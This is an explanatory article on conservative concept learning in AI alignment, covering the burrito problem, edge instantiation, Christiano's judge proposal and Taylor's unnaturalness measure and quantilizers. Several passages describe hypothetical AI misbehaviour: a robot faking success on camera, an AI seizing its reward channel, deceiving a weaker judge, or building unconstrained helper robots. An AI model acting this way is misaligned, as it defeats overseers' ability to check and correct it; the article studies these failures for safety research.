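# Conservative concept learning and the task of making two identical strawberries

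## What a task-directed AI is, and how it learns what to make

Conservative concept learning is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what the people in charge of them intend. It concerns an AI that has to make something after seeing examples of what its users want. Examples never specify this completely, so an AI that searches hard enough for a good solution may come up with an object that fits every example but that nobody would have accepted. According to the proposal, the AI should therefore learn a narrow category that is general enough to allow new instances but includes as little as possible beyond what the examples show.

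Eliezer Yudkowsky, Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed the idea in about 2015 and 2016. Yudkowsky also proposed the strawberry task, a thought experiment in which an AI must place on a plate two strawberries identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, and do nothing else. Both reflect the hope that people could safely use a very powerful AI if they gave it only limited jobs.

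### Limited jobs and open-ended goals

A task-directed AI is an advanced AI that carries out limited jobs its users give it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a "genie", in contrast to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own initiative. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task as something that a bounded amount of effort and resources can finish. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on alignment. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as versatile as a person.) Painting a house is a task in this sense, but making people as happy as possible is not, because more effort could always make them happier.

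A genie should be safer than a sovereign partly because its users are still there while it works, so it can ask them about an ambiguous instruction, provided it notices the ambiguity. Its jobs are also limited to some region of space and some stretch of time. It needs less power, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, sums up the benefit of limited powers as "don't run the search", meaning that designers would rather have an AI that never looks for dangerous plans than one that looks and then has to reject them. Describing a single job should also be easier than describing everything people value. Telling an AI what counts as curing cancer without killing the patients is hard, but it doesn't require describing most of ethics.

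Arbital still rates the problem as "insanely difficult" rather than "impossibly difficult", and adds that a genie's owners will be tempted to misuse it for as long as they have it. Yudkowsky notes that keeping the AI weak is also harder than it sounds, because extra power helps with almost any goal and designers would have to suppress the drive towards it throughout the system.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that asking people questions helps much. In the comments on the Arbital article, he described a variant of the genie that predicts what its user would answer and only occasionally checks with the real person. He argued that this variant could fail catastrophically only where a prediction was wrong or where the original genie would also have failed, and that it would avoid the crippling burden of involving a human in every medium-term or long-term decision. Yudkowsky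 thought that predicting people well enough was probably much harder than getting an AI to do a small job carefully. They disagreed mainly about how bad the errors would be. Christiano expected tolerable errors, because even a halfway competent predictor would not forecast that a user would order their own death. Yudkowsky worried that a strong search might find the one lethal proposal the user would approve by mistake.

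An AI does not have a reason to stop working on a job just because the job can end. In a 2016 Stanford talk, transcribed as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a robot that has to fill a cauldron. Its score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The robot can't score above 1, but it ranks its plans by expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron ends up full, and that probability never quite reaches 1. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* adds numbers to the example. If building extra machines to keep refilling the cauldron raises the probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, the robot chooses the plan with the extra machines, even if the workshop floods, because flooding doesn't lower its score.

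### Just paint the cars pink

*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a safe task-directed AI as one that a person could ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink, and that would *just* paint them pink. The word "just" rules out many things. The AI must not fill all the space it can reach with tiny pink cars. It must not paint everything in the world pink in case some of it counts as a car, or use cheaper white paint because white looks pink under pink light. If it builds microscopic machines or a second AI to do the painting, they must not keep copying themselves after the cars are painted. It must not shoot people who stand between the sprayer and a car. Even an order to disturb as little else as possible could go wrong. For example, the AI might alter people's brains so that nobody noticed the new colour.

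These failures do not all have the same cause. The self-copying machines and the shootings concern what else happens while the AI does the job. The white paint and, in part, the tiny cars result from the AI's poor grasp of what "pink" or "car" was supposed to cover. It is not obvious how to give the AI a better one. If the user holds a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and says "do this", the AI receives only an array of pixels, and it might take the goal to be more pink pixels, or more people taking pictures of cars.

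### Seven answers and four rules

People usually teach a machine a category by showing it labelled examples. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* explains that a "concept" in machine learning is a rule that includes some things and excludes others. The goal concept is the category of things or outcomes that the users want the AI to bring about. In a number puzzle from Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, someone has a category of numbers in mind and, when asked about seven numbers, says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in it and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. At least four rules fit these answers, which shows how little a few examples can tell a learner about the intended category.

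| Rule | What it admits besides 3, 5, 13 and 19 |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many others, −1 and 9^999 among them |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Nothing |

A learner that looks for the simplest rule will stop at "all odd numbers". All three of the excluded numbers are even, so oddness already separates the two groups and the learner has no reason to add another condition. It will then accept 9^999, a number 954 digits long, as readily as it accepts 7. Using the bare list of accepted examples as the rule would rule out every wrong number, but also every new one, so an AI whose job is to make another instance could only refuse.

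Between the two, the order of the rules is less certain than it looks in the table. Arbital treats the primes rule as slightly more complicated than the odd numbers from 3 to 19, and the bare list as not simple at all. Emma Borhanian, commenting on Yudkowsky's version of the puzzle, asked whether the bare list is really more complex than the primes. Writing out a definition of "prime" (a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide evenly) takes some space, perhaps more than listing four small numbers. She thought it would take more examples before the definition became the simpler option. That seems right for a learner that starts from nothing, because each new example lengthens the list but not the definition. A learner that already has the notion of a prime from elsewhere has to add very little to state the rule. So what counts as a simple rule depends on the language in which the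 learner writes its rules, which can't be determined from the seven answers.

The four rules are also a tiny sample of those that fit. Even if the category covers only whole numbers from 1 to 28, seven answers settle seven of the numbers and leave 21 open, so 2^21 different categories, about two million, fit the answers. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) does the same calculation for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. There are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible ways to sort them into two groups. No realistic set of examples narrows these down to one, so the learner's built-in preferences determine which of the remaining rules it picks, and those preferences may not match what the user had in mind.

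### Why a hard search ends up somewhere strange

A loose rule may do no harm for a long time if the AI only sorts what people bring to it, because nobody is likely to bring it 9^999. The rule becomes a problem when the AI has to produce an instance itself and searches everything the rule allows for the one that scores best.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the standard explanation in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimises an objective that depends on only *k* of the *n* variables in its world, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. This happens because variables trade off against one another. If pushing an ignored variable to its limit improves the system's score on the objective even slightly, the objective gives the system no reason to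 avoid doing so.

The stock example dates from 2001, when the AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers should then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the AI has an amount of matter *M* and uses *m* for each smile, it gets *M*/*m* smiles. The objective depends on the number of smiles, not their size, so the best plan makes *m* as small as possible while the learned rule still classifies the result as a smile. Arbital stresses that the problem comes from optimisation as well as vagueness, because the top scorer in a vague category tends to be extreme, even though an object drawn at random might well be ordinary.

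Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, thought the story contradicted itself because it requires an AI clever enough to take over a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He pointed out that engineers can train even simple networks to see that difference. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that seeing the difference is the trivial part. Suppose the training set has three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. A superintelligence that later meets a molecular smiley can tell that it isn't an ordinary face, but it must still classify the smiley as positive or negative, and both classifications fit the training set. People know which is right because they know what they wanted from the machine, and none of the examples contained that information.

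Yudkowsky has the stronger argument in this exchange, though Hibbard's reply suggests a partial remedy, in which the trainers add molecular smileys to the set, labelled as wrong. That only handles the odd cases someone has thought of. If one extreme is blocked, the search is liable to settle on the next. In Arbital's version of the cauldron story, a robot ordered to move no more than 50 kilograms builds other robots that have no such orders. Even a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough because, as Yudkowsky observed, an AI could satisfy it by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles.

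Russell's "often" needs some defending. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts his point where the AI drives some quantity to unusual levels, but finds it less obvious where the quantity only has to reach a plausible value. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme settings are likely only if the AI knows its environment perfectly, which no real AI will. The cauldron example counts against treating either argument as a general reassurance. A full cauldron is plausible, and the robot's uncertainty about whether the water will stay put makes the extra machines worth building. Whether a given AI would go that far depends on whether its objective penalises effort.

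Milder versions turn up in practice. Christiano relayed an account from Chelsea Finn, who works on robot learning, of a robot that first learned to recognise success at a task, which he remembered as putting a block into a slot. It then learned to act so as to produce what it recognised. The robot held the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, although it was far away. He believed that the researchers fixed this by also giving the robot the positions of its joints. The block, the molecular smiley and 9^999 are all edge cases, meaning that they formally satisfy a learned concept but differ from the examples in ways that matter.

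### A boundary that is simple and tight

A conservative concept is meant to exclude edge cases without anyone having to list them. In March 2016, Yudkowsky defined it as a concept with a relatively simple boundary around the positive examples that admits as few things as possible. Taylor had written about "conservative classifiers" in October 2015. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the research agenda that Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote at MIRI, includes conservative concepts as one of its eight topics.

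The definition's two requirements, simplicity and small size, conflict by design. The simplest concept includes the edge cases, while the smallest contains only the listed examples. The definition doesn't specify how much extra complexity is justified to make a concept smaller. In the number puzzle, switching from the odd numbers between 3 and 19 to the primes in that range excludes only two more numbers, 9 and 15, but requires defining "prime". Yudkowsky offers both rules as acceptable answers. Taylor and colleagues admitted that it was not yet clear what a reasonable conservative concept is, or even whether such concepts form a natural kind.

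Under the simplest rule, designers must think of each bad case in advance and supply a counterexample. A conservative learner can use whatever the good examples have in common, including things nobody thought to mention. This is why Yudkowsky hoped that an AI shown only wholesome burritos would not make a poisonous one. For smiles, Arbital suggests, the concept might come to require a real human head belonging to a person who is feeling pleasure. That is much closer to what Hibbard wanted than molecular smileys are, but an AI with this concept might still produce smiles by giving people heroin, even if it also kept to familiar methods.

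## The burrito problem: learning a narrow concept from a few examples

Yudkowsky's main example for the proposal is the burrito problem. As Arbital states it, a task-directed AI has to make a real burrito that a person can safely eat, not just something that looks like one. The trainers have shown it five burritos and five things that aren't burritos, and it now has to make a sixth burrito.

As in the number puzzle, a list of the approved examples would leave the AI nothing new to make. Here the list also isn't simple by any standard, because it would have to give the position of every atom, and a 300-gram burrito contains more than 10^25 of them.

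The opposite extreme is the simplest rule that separates the two groups. If the five non-burritos were things like bricks and shoes, that rule might be little more than "soft, tube-shaped and made mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen". Botulinum toxin consists mostly of the same four elements, so a burrito laced with it would satisfy the rule. An AI with no motive to poison anyone might still use tainted filling if it were cheaper or easier to get, because the rule doesn't exclude it.

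### One poison at a time

Unless the AI is shown a poisoned burrito labeled as wrong, it has no reason to add "and not poisonous" to its rule, just as the learner had no reason to look past oddness in the number puzzle. Yudkowsky argued against relying on the obvious remedy of adding such an example.

Now the trainers add a burrito that contains botulinum toxin. The old rule accepts it, but the label is "no", so the rule has to change. A small change is enough, and "no botulinum toxin" may be a smaller change than "no poison". In that case, the AI still accepts a burrito that contains ricin. If the trainers add one of those too, the AI may still accept a burrito that contains iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine.

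These three poisons have little in common as substances. Botulinum toxin comes from a bacterium and blocks the nerve signals that move muscles, while ricin comes from castor beans and stops cells from making proteins. Iodine-131 behaves chemically like the ordinary iodine in table salt but does its damage by radiation. They all harm the person who eats them, which is hard to express in a rule about what burritos contain. A learner that knew a lot of human biology might well infer "harmful to eat" after one or two examples. Yudkowsky says only that it may not make this inference, and the trainers could find out only by thinking of the next poison themselves.

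Each wholesome burrito is free of botulinum toxin, ricin and iodine-131, and also of every poison that nobody has thought of or discovered. A conservative learner might therefore settle on the rule "a wheat tortilla around rice, beans, cheese and meat, in about these amounts, and nothing else". That rule is short, allows a sixth burrito and excludes all three poisons without mentioning them. Yudkowsky hopes to shift "some of the workload" from negative examples to positive ones.

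How much of the workload shifts depends on how the AI describes burritos. "Beans" must also be a narrow concept, because badly canned vegetables are a classic source of botulism. If the AI describes burritos by how they look to a camera, even the tightest boundary can't separate a poisoned burrito from a wholesome one that produces the same image. Arbital therefore proposes drawing the boundary in the AI's model of the objects that cause its images, though this leaves the problem of an AI that fools its own sensors. A tight boundary can also pick up accidents of the examples. In *the radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, Stuart Armstrong imagines that all the example burritos contain extra carbon-14 because of a distant gamma-ray burst, so ordinary burritos no longer qualify once the radiation has faded.

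### Only a penalty on false positives?

A reader of the Arbital article asked whether all this comes down to a simple classifier that avoids false positives, meaning things it accepts and shouldn't. Existing techniques can already make a classifier more reluctant to say yes than to say no, and the reader wondered why they wouldn't find a conservative boundary by default. Another commenter wrote the idea out as a loss, the quantity that a learner tries to make small:

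loss = 100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (complexity)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much simplicity matters compared with accuracy. The factor of 100 makes the penalty for wrongly accepting something a hundred times the penalty for wrongly rejecting it.

Yudkowsky resisted this summary. He replied that every classifier is in some sense meant to avoid false positives, so the description is informative only if it specifies how to avoid them. He was concerned that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the trainers don't know about. The AI then lacks the information to work out what they meant, and the safest thing it can do is stay very close to what they approved.

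The burrito example supports Yudkowsky's point if the learner measures the false positive rate on its training examples. The loose rule about soft tubes accepts all five burritos and none of the five other things, so both of its error rates are zero. The tighter rule about tortillas and fillings has the same error rates but is more complex, so the loose rule scores better under the formula. Raising the factor from 100 to a million would not change this, because the factor multiplies a rate of zero. If the rate instead covered everything the AI might ever make, the formula would express what Yudkowsky wants, but nobody could calculate it without already knowing which of those things are poisonous.

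A heavier penalty can still help if something supplies the missing negative cases. One commenter suggested that classifiers trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, may learn more conservative boundaries. Another option is to penalize the learner for everything it accepts, labelled or not. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, proposed this in *Open-Category Classification*. His classifier can output "unknown", and the penalty grows with the share of all possible inputs that it assigns to a known class. A separate penalty on complexity is meant to stop it from drawing a tiny, contorted region around each example.

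This is much closer to a conservative concept than the commenter's formula is, because it penalizes a loose rule even when the rule makes no mistakes on the examples. In the discussion below Turner's post, someone suggested multiplying the volume by the error, but then a classifier that called everything unknown would have a volume of zero and so a perfect score. The two have to be added instead. For a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of thresholds, one can calculate the volume exactly from the thresholds, but it is hard to measure for neural networks, and Turner could only suggest approximations. He proposed first comparing his classifier with an ordinary one on inputs small enough to list in full.

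### Cooking instead of nanomachines

A terrible process can still produce a perfectly good burrito. Yudkowsky therefore paired conservative concepts with conservative planning. Other things being equal, the AI should buy ingredients at a shop and cook them rather than build nanomachines (molecule-scale machines) that assemble a burrito. Cooking is the normal way to make burritos, and it also resembles steps in plans that people have approved before. Arbital mentions both standards without choosing between them. They could conflict, since no user would approve of certain very common ways of producing things, and a user may have approved something unusual last week.

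Another of Yudkowsky's examples is set in a computer game. The AI watches human players run around, then controls a character that has to move a box to the end of a room. This character can fly, but a conservative plan keeps it on the ground because that is how the players moved.

Yudkowsky expects conservative planning to serve as a backup when another safeguard fails, and insists that its purpose isn't to cripple the AI. For example, the order to paint all the cars pink might come with an impact measure, a penalty for changing more of the world than the job requires. If that measure had a loophole, the AI might plan to turn all the matter within reach into pink cars. Such a plan would have to include steps like taking stars apart for materials. The AI would not take those steps automatically, even though the impact measure allowed them, because they don't resemble anything in its record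 of approved or familiar steps.

Sometimes the unusual method is better. Synthesising the burrito with a nanomachine, for example, might have fewer side effects than any other plan. For such cases Yudkowsky suggests flagging, in which the AI marks the unfamiliar step and shows it to the user before acting. There are then two research problems. One is how to make an AI search for plans with few unusual steps, and the other is how to let it plan freely and have it report the unusual steps accurately.

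Reporting demands less of the planner but more of the user, who has to understand what a nanomachine would do before approving it. It also matters which part of the AI does the reporting. Years later Yudkowsky wrote a set of safety principles for a work of fiction, as he explains in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. ("Corrigibility" is the quality that lets people correct an AI or switch it off.) The principles belong to an imaginary civilisation that wants to be able to build a limited AI in a hurry, and *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reprints them. Under one of them, the component that checks whether a plan is safe must never be the same algorithm that searches for plans. It should only answer yes or no and raise warnings, and the search must not use its answers to shape the plans. This seems right for flagging too, because a planner that could see which steps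 set off the flag could look for harmful steps that didn't.

An AI that plans conservatively, passing over unfamiliar methods, will do worse than one that doesn't whenever an unfamiliar method is much better. A commenter on Yudkowsky's list of open problems raises this objection and suggests first trying to make direct imitation of people effective. An AI that imitates how people make burritos uses normal methods without any theory of conservatism. The commenter assumed that the argument for the burrito proposal must be that it is easier to carry out.

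### Three failures, and a search inside the boundary

Yudkowsky hoped that conservatism would help with failures that Arbital describes separately, including edge instantiation and unforeseen maximums. Edge instantiation is the tendency of a hard search to end at an extreme, as with the molecular smiley faces. An AI that stays near the middle of what people have already approved avoids those extremes. An unforeseen maximum is a solution the designers never imagined that scores higher on their objective than the one they had in mind. An AI that stays close to approved examples won't automatically end up with solutions that nobody has considered.

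The remaining failure takes time to appear. Arbital's *Context disaster* calls it a context disaster when an AI behaves well during development but not once it is smarter or has more freedom. An AI might cook burritos for years only because it knows no other way, and its owners might conclude that it is safe. If it then learned enough chemistry to find other ways, a sufficiently conservative AI would still go on cooking, because the new options don't resemble the approved ones.

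Conservatism therefore must not fail, and Yudkowsky was not confident that it wouldn't. An AI that searches powerfully will also search for loopholes in whatever its designers meant by "conservative". He thought the central notion might be simple enough to have no loopholes, but also that a simple, narrow concept might still include dangerous things that enough optimisation could find.

A narrow concept isn't enough to keep the AI from choosing a lethal burrito, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the concept admits 10^18 different burritos, and one in a billion of them would kill someone. If the AI picked one at random, the risk would be one in a billion. But the concept still includes a billion lethal burritos. If the AI looks for the burrito with the longest shelf life, and the best preservative is a poison in an amount just small enough to fit the concept, the AI will choose a lethal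 one. The risk then depends on whether lethal burritos do well on the quality the AI is searching for, and their rarity gives almost no protection.

Arbital proposes two fixes. The first is to have the AI flag unusual burritos to the user, as well as unusual methods, but this brings back the ordinary difficulties of having people check things. The second is a stricter definition of "conservative". Suppose the AI is searching for a burrito that would keep for ten years, and exactly one burrito inside the boundary would. Under the stricter definition, that burrito is not conservative, because it is the only one with the property the AI was searching for.

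Yudkowsky immediately saw a problem with the stricter definition. Anything the AI decides to make has at least one special property, because the AI planned it. If that property counts, every planned event is exceptional, and the AI can't do anything without flagging it. Excluding the property requires a principled way to distinguish it from the suspicious ones, and the article doesn't offer one. Another difficulty is that the top-scoring option in any search differs from the rest in its score by definition.

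Under the fictional principles, the AI should use an ordinary banana when one will do, not one genetically engineered for the purpose. But it should not choose the *least* surprising solution, because an extremely ordinary solution may be strange in other respects. An AI that tried to make the most typical burrito possible would be optimising as hard as one that tried to make the longest-lasting one. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* asks for a reasonably unsurprising solution, and adds that no part of the AI should look for the best answer to a problem whose model it has learned, only for an adequate one. Much of the safety then comes from not searching hard, which puts less optimisation pressure on the concept's boundary.

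### The thing most likely to be a burrito

Christiano doubted that designers needed a special notion of conservatism. In March 2016, he suggested that the AI keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing (Christiano 2016). This seemed to him the most natural approach. He conceded that it needs a good distribution over meanings, but thought that Yudkowsky's method needed one too.

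Yudkowsky replied with a case in which the examples include fresh burritos, labelled yes, and stale ones, labelled no. An AI that maximises the probability of a yes might remove every trace of staleness, or try to make the burrito even fresher, for instance by using raw chicken instead of cooked. He admitted that the AI might avoid this by itself if one of its hypotheses was that a burrito can be too fresh, but he didn't think anyone could assume it would.

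Whether he is right depends on which hypotheses are in the mixture. Suppose an AI gives 70% weight to "anything fresher than the stale ones" and 30% to "about as fresh as the good examples, and no fresher". A normal fresh burrito fits both descriptions, so the AI is certain that it's a burrito. The one with raw chicken fits only the broader description and scores 70%. Christiano's method therefore picks the normal burrito without anyone having programmed caution into it. Without the narrower hypothesis, the method loses this advantage. If the remaining rule also gives slightly more confidence to fresher burritos, say 98% for the normal one and 99.9% for the raw one, the AI serves raw chicken.

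With enough hypotheses about what a burrito is, the object most likely to be one fits nearly all of them, and only a narrow range of objects does. Yudkowsky wrote that satisfying many hypotheses well might be a way to implement conservatism, but that for systems not far above human ability, it might be easier to engineer the caution directly.

Neither man mentioned that, under this method, the object most certain to count as a burrito is an exact copy of one of the five examples. Such a copy satisfies every hypothesis that fits the examples, including the bare list. To make one, the AI would need the kind of molecular machinery that conservative planning is meant to avoid.

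Yudkowsky also worried about a problem that considering more hypotheses may not fix. The AI might learn how people decide what is a burrito, then show them a bizarre object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain that it is one. Any hypothesis that defines a burrito by people's reactions would give that object a very high probability. A narrow concept would exclude it because it looks nothing like the examples, provided the concept is about burritos and not about reactions.

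### A judge that someone can run

Three days later, Christiano (2016) asked what the word "burrito" was supposed to refer to. The designers might show the AI some examples and hope that it extends them to new cases as they intended. He felt "hopeless" about that approach. Or they might have a judge, a process they can run that, given enough time, decides whether a thing is a burrito. A burrito is then whatever the judge would accept, and the only remaining worry is that the AI is wrong about the judge's verdict.

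Christiano argued that if there is such a judge, the designers don't need to build in conservative concepts. The AI can learn by reinforcement, getting a reward when the judge accepts its burrito. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the AI could earn a high reward by making only things that fall under it. A good learner looks for ways to earn a high reward, so it should find this one or something at least as good. The designers might still study conservative concepts to understand what the learner was doing.

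The argument works only if the penalty for a bad mistake is large enough. If a lethal burrito reduces the AI's reward no more than a soggy one does, an AI that kills one customer in a million can have almost the same average score as one that never kills anybody. Training then barely favors the safe concept. Christiano's conclusion therefore requires a judge that catches rare disasters during training and a reward that penalizes them heavily.

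Yudkowsky said the whole argument puzzled him. It seemed to him much simpler to generalise cautiously from sample burritos than to define an ideal standard. An ideal standard would have to cover every poison people could detect with enough computing power, which might require a theory of what their idealised versions would advise. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a physical rating machine that nobody could tamper with. An AI might seize control of its reward channel, or use a poison unknown to the machine's builders.

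Christiano answered that the key question was how strong the judge has to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but he found the situation much less frightening if the judge only has to be modestly more powerful than the AI that makes the burritos. A judge that checks a random 1% of the burritos can use 50 times the producer's resources on each one and still use, on average, only half as much as the producer (0.01 × 50 = 0.5). He thought that a modestly stronger judge would probably be enough, "but I'm certainly not sure".

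These random checks shape what the AI learns, but they don't stop a bad burrito from being served, since 99 out of 100 go out without being judged. This is one reason it matters what the judge can examine. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's list, Christiano gave the judge several advantages. It would assess the steps of a plan before the AI took them. It could also inspect the producer's computations and the training that led to them, and change the training to make the computations easier to understand. He still didn't think one could simply ask the judge whether a burrito was good, because even a producer weaker than the judge might happen on a line of thought the judge had missed and use it to deceive the judge. He called this the biggest open problem for his approach, though he expected that some strategy would let the judge win.

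### What experiments could settle

Christiano granted that one could defend Yudkowsky's hope for correct generalisation, and also his doubts about building a good enough judge. But he disagreed that designers must work on conservatism themselves. The case for leaving it to the learning algorithm seemed "quite strong" to him, and he didn't think Yudkowsky had made a case against it. He took the same view of nearly all the problems in building a task-directed AI. For example, people would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn from this to avoid them. Researchers have often programmed by hand what machines later learned to do better, and he thought this was happening even with reasoning about probability. He therefore thought it made sense to treat everything as a learning problem first, and to work by hand only on the parts that proved hard.

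Yudkowsky didn't object to trying both approaches in parallel. He feared what would happen if people relied on a system whose workings they didn't understand, and he doubted that good results with weak systems would reveal much about strong ones.

Christiano described the disagreement over which problems learning would solve as empirical, and much of it is. Researchers can run relevant experiments without a superintelligence. They can give a learner fresh and stale examples, have it search for the item it rates most likely to be a positive example, and see whether it overshoots. They can train one system with a plain reward and another with a built-in preference for narrow concepts, then count the bad mistakes each makes. They can also vary a judge's computing power to find out when a producer begins to fool it.

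Measuring the learner more carefully would not establish what a judge *should* accept. For example, it is up to the people who will eat a burrito to decide whether one with a trace of some mildly harmful preservative is good enough.

Yudkowsky's main reservation was about timing. If simple learners went wrong in the way he predicted, Christiano could say that better prediction would fix it. Even if that were true, Yudkowsky wasn't sure the world would last until then. If small models instead learned the concept perfectly, Yudkowsky could say that the test problems were just like the training problems, so the experiment hadn't tested the step that matters, generalizing from familiar cases to very different ones. Tests with new cases deliberately unlike the old ones would answer part of this objection, but they couldn't include the options that only a much more capable AI would discover, which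 worried him most.

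## The printed burrito: measuring how far a product strays from its examples

A conservative concept should include few things beyond its examples, but Yudkowsky's definition gives no way to measure how far a new burrito strays from them. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor (2015) proposed a measure without using examples of non-burritos. She compared the probability that a system produces a given burrito with the probability that the ordinary way of making burritos produces the same one.

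In Taylor's setup, a nanofactory assembles burritos atom by atom from files. The system has a file for each example burrito that records the position of every atom. It also has a hypercomputer, an imaginary computer with no limit on what it can calculate. The system uses it to run a version of Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of learning that considers every explanation a computer program could express and gives more weight to the simpler ones. This produces a probability distribution *b* over burrito files, called the natural distribution, which models whatever process produced the examples. If *b* is accurate, printing a file drawn at random from it is about as safe as ordering another burrito from the same kitchen.

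The factory may not be able to print every burrito, however. The ones it can print form the feasible set *F*. The system could keep drawing from *b* until it got a burrito in *F*. But *F* might contain only burritos full of microscopic hostile AIs. Solomonoff induction gives every file a nonzero probability, so the system would eventually draw one of these, and the factory would print it.

### Ten bits

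Taylor's measure of this danger is the number of bits of unnaturalness:

bits of unnaturalness of *F* = −log₂(probability that a burrito drawn from *b* is in *F*)

If the factory can print 1 in every 1,024 natural burritos, sampling from *b* restricted to *F* has 10 bits of unnaturalness, since 1,024 is 2^10. Each extra bit means the printable burritos are half as common. Taylor thought that even a one-in-a-million burrito, at about 20 bits, was unlikely to be dangerous.

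A system might choose its burritos in some other way, with a distribution *f* of its own. The general definition covers this case too:

bits of unnaturalness of *f* = log₂(largest value of *f*(*x*)/*b*(*x*) over all burritos *x* that *f* can produce)

The two definitions agree when *f* is *b* restricted to *F*. Restricting *b* to 1 in 1,024 burritos makes each of those burritos 1,024 times as likely, so the largest ratio is 1,024.

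The measure comes with a guarantee. Let *c*(*x*) be the harm that burrito *x* does, which may be zero but not negative. If *f* has *u* bits of unnaturalness, then *f*(*x*) is at most 2^*u* × *b*(*x*) for every burrito. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*x*) and adding up over all burritos gives

expected harm under *f* = Σ *f*(*x*)*c*(*x*) ≤ Σ 2^*u* *b*(*x*)*c*(*x*) = 2^*u* × expected harm under *b*

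We can bound the risk without knowing what *c* is. If one natural burrito in ten million is lethal, then at 10 bits, at most 1,024 in ten million printed burritos are lethal, or about one in 9,800. The risk gets that high only if every lethal burrito is printable. If lethal burritos are no more common in *F* than elsewhere, the risk doesn't rise at all.

Unnaturalness is a property of a way of choosing burritos, not of a single burrito. An accurate *b* gives any exact arrangement of atoms almost no probability, because kitchens never make the same burrito twice. A system that always printed one arrangement would therefore be extremely unnatural, even if it was copying one of the examples. Searching hard for an extreme burrito also raises unnaturalness. The earlier concept admits 10^18 burritos, of which a billion are lethal. If all of them are equally likely under *b*, a system that always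 makes the longest-lasting one has about 60 bits of unnaturalness. The guarantee then multiplies a risk of one in a billion by 10^18, so its upper bound on the probability of a lethal burrito exceeds 1 and rules out nothing.

### Picking at random from the best

Taylor used the same inequality to design an agent that limits how hard it searches. The agent, called a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top few percent as its feasible set, and picks one of those at random. If it keeps the top 1%, each remaining action becomes 100 times as likely as before, an increase of about 6.6 bits. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, states that the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution when the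 agent picks from the top 10%, and at most 100 times when it picks from the top 1%.

In the shelf-life example, a quantilizer with a 1% cutoff picks at random from the top 10^16 burritos. Even if all one billion lethal burritos are among them, the chance of picking one is one in ten million, instead of a certainty.

No other rule with the same limit gets a better average score than a quantilizer. Suppose the designers allow any action to become at most 100 times as likely as it is in the trusted distribution. To get the highest average score, they would raise the probability of the best action to its limit, then that of the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. That happens when they have used up the best 1% of the trusted distribution, and the result is a quantilizer.

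An agent that aims only for a good enough score might build a second AI that maximises the score, because that is an effective way to reach its target. MIRI points out that a quantilizer can avoid this if building such an AI is very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

An approximation that takes little compute is to draw *N* actions from the trusted distribution and keep the best. An action can win only if it is among the *N* draws, so it becomes at most *N* times as likely, and the best of 100 has the same limit as the top 1%. People already use this method, called best-of-N sampling, to choose among a language model's answers by scoring them with a learned reward model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that with a well-chosen *N* it is optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen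 answer beats one from a reference model. If *N* is too large, the method starts to pick answers that the reward model overrates. They penalise the excess when answers become more than a chosen *M* times as likely as under the reference model, and prove that performance then doesn't fall as *N* grows. But win rate counts a disastrous answer as one lost comparison, the same as a dull answer, so this result doesn't help much with rare catastrophes.

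*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists quantilizers among the methods based on the intuition that finding a way to game the score takes more optimisation than finding the behaviour the designers wanted. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), whether it helps to search harder, by picking from a smaller top fraction, depends on how often the score is extremely wrong. If extreme errors are rarer than extremely good outcomes, shrinking the fraction keeps helping. If they are more common, the benefit disappears and a harder search can eventually make the true result worse.

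*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that can settle in any state of its world, where a few states display a false reward. The agent should choose at random among the states whose displayed reward meets a threshold, because the state with the highest reading could well be corrupt. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and one state in 10,000 is corrupt, the best threshold under the paper's bound is 1 − √(1/10,000), or 0.99. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves more generally that a capable enough agent maximising a stand-in for what people want will cause a catastrophe unless the stand-in is astronomically detailed. If the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, it can improve on the present even with a crude stand-in.

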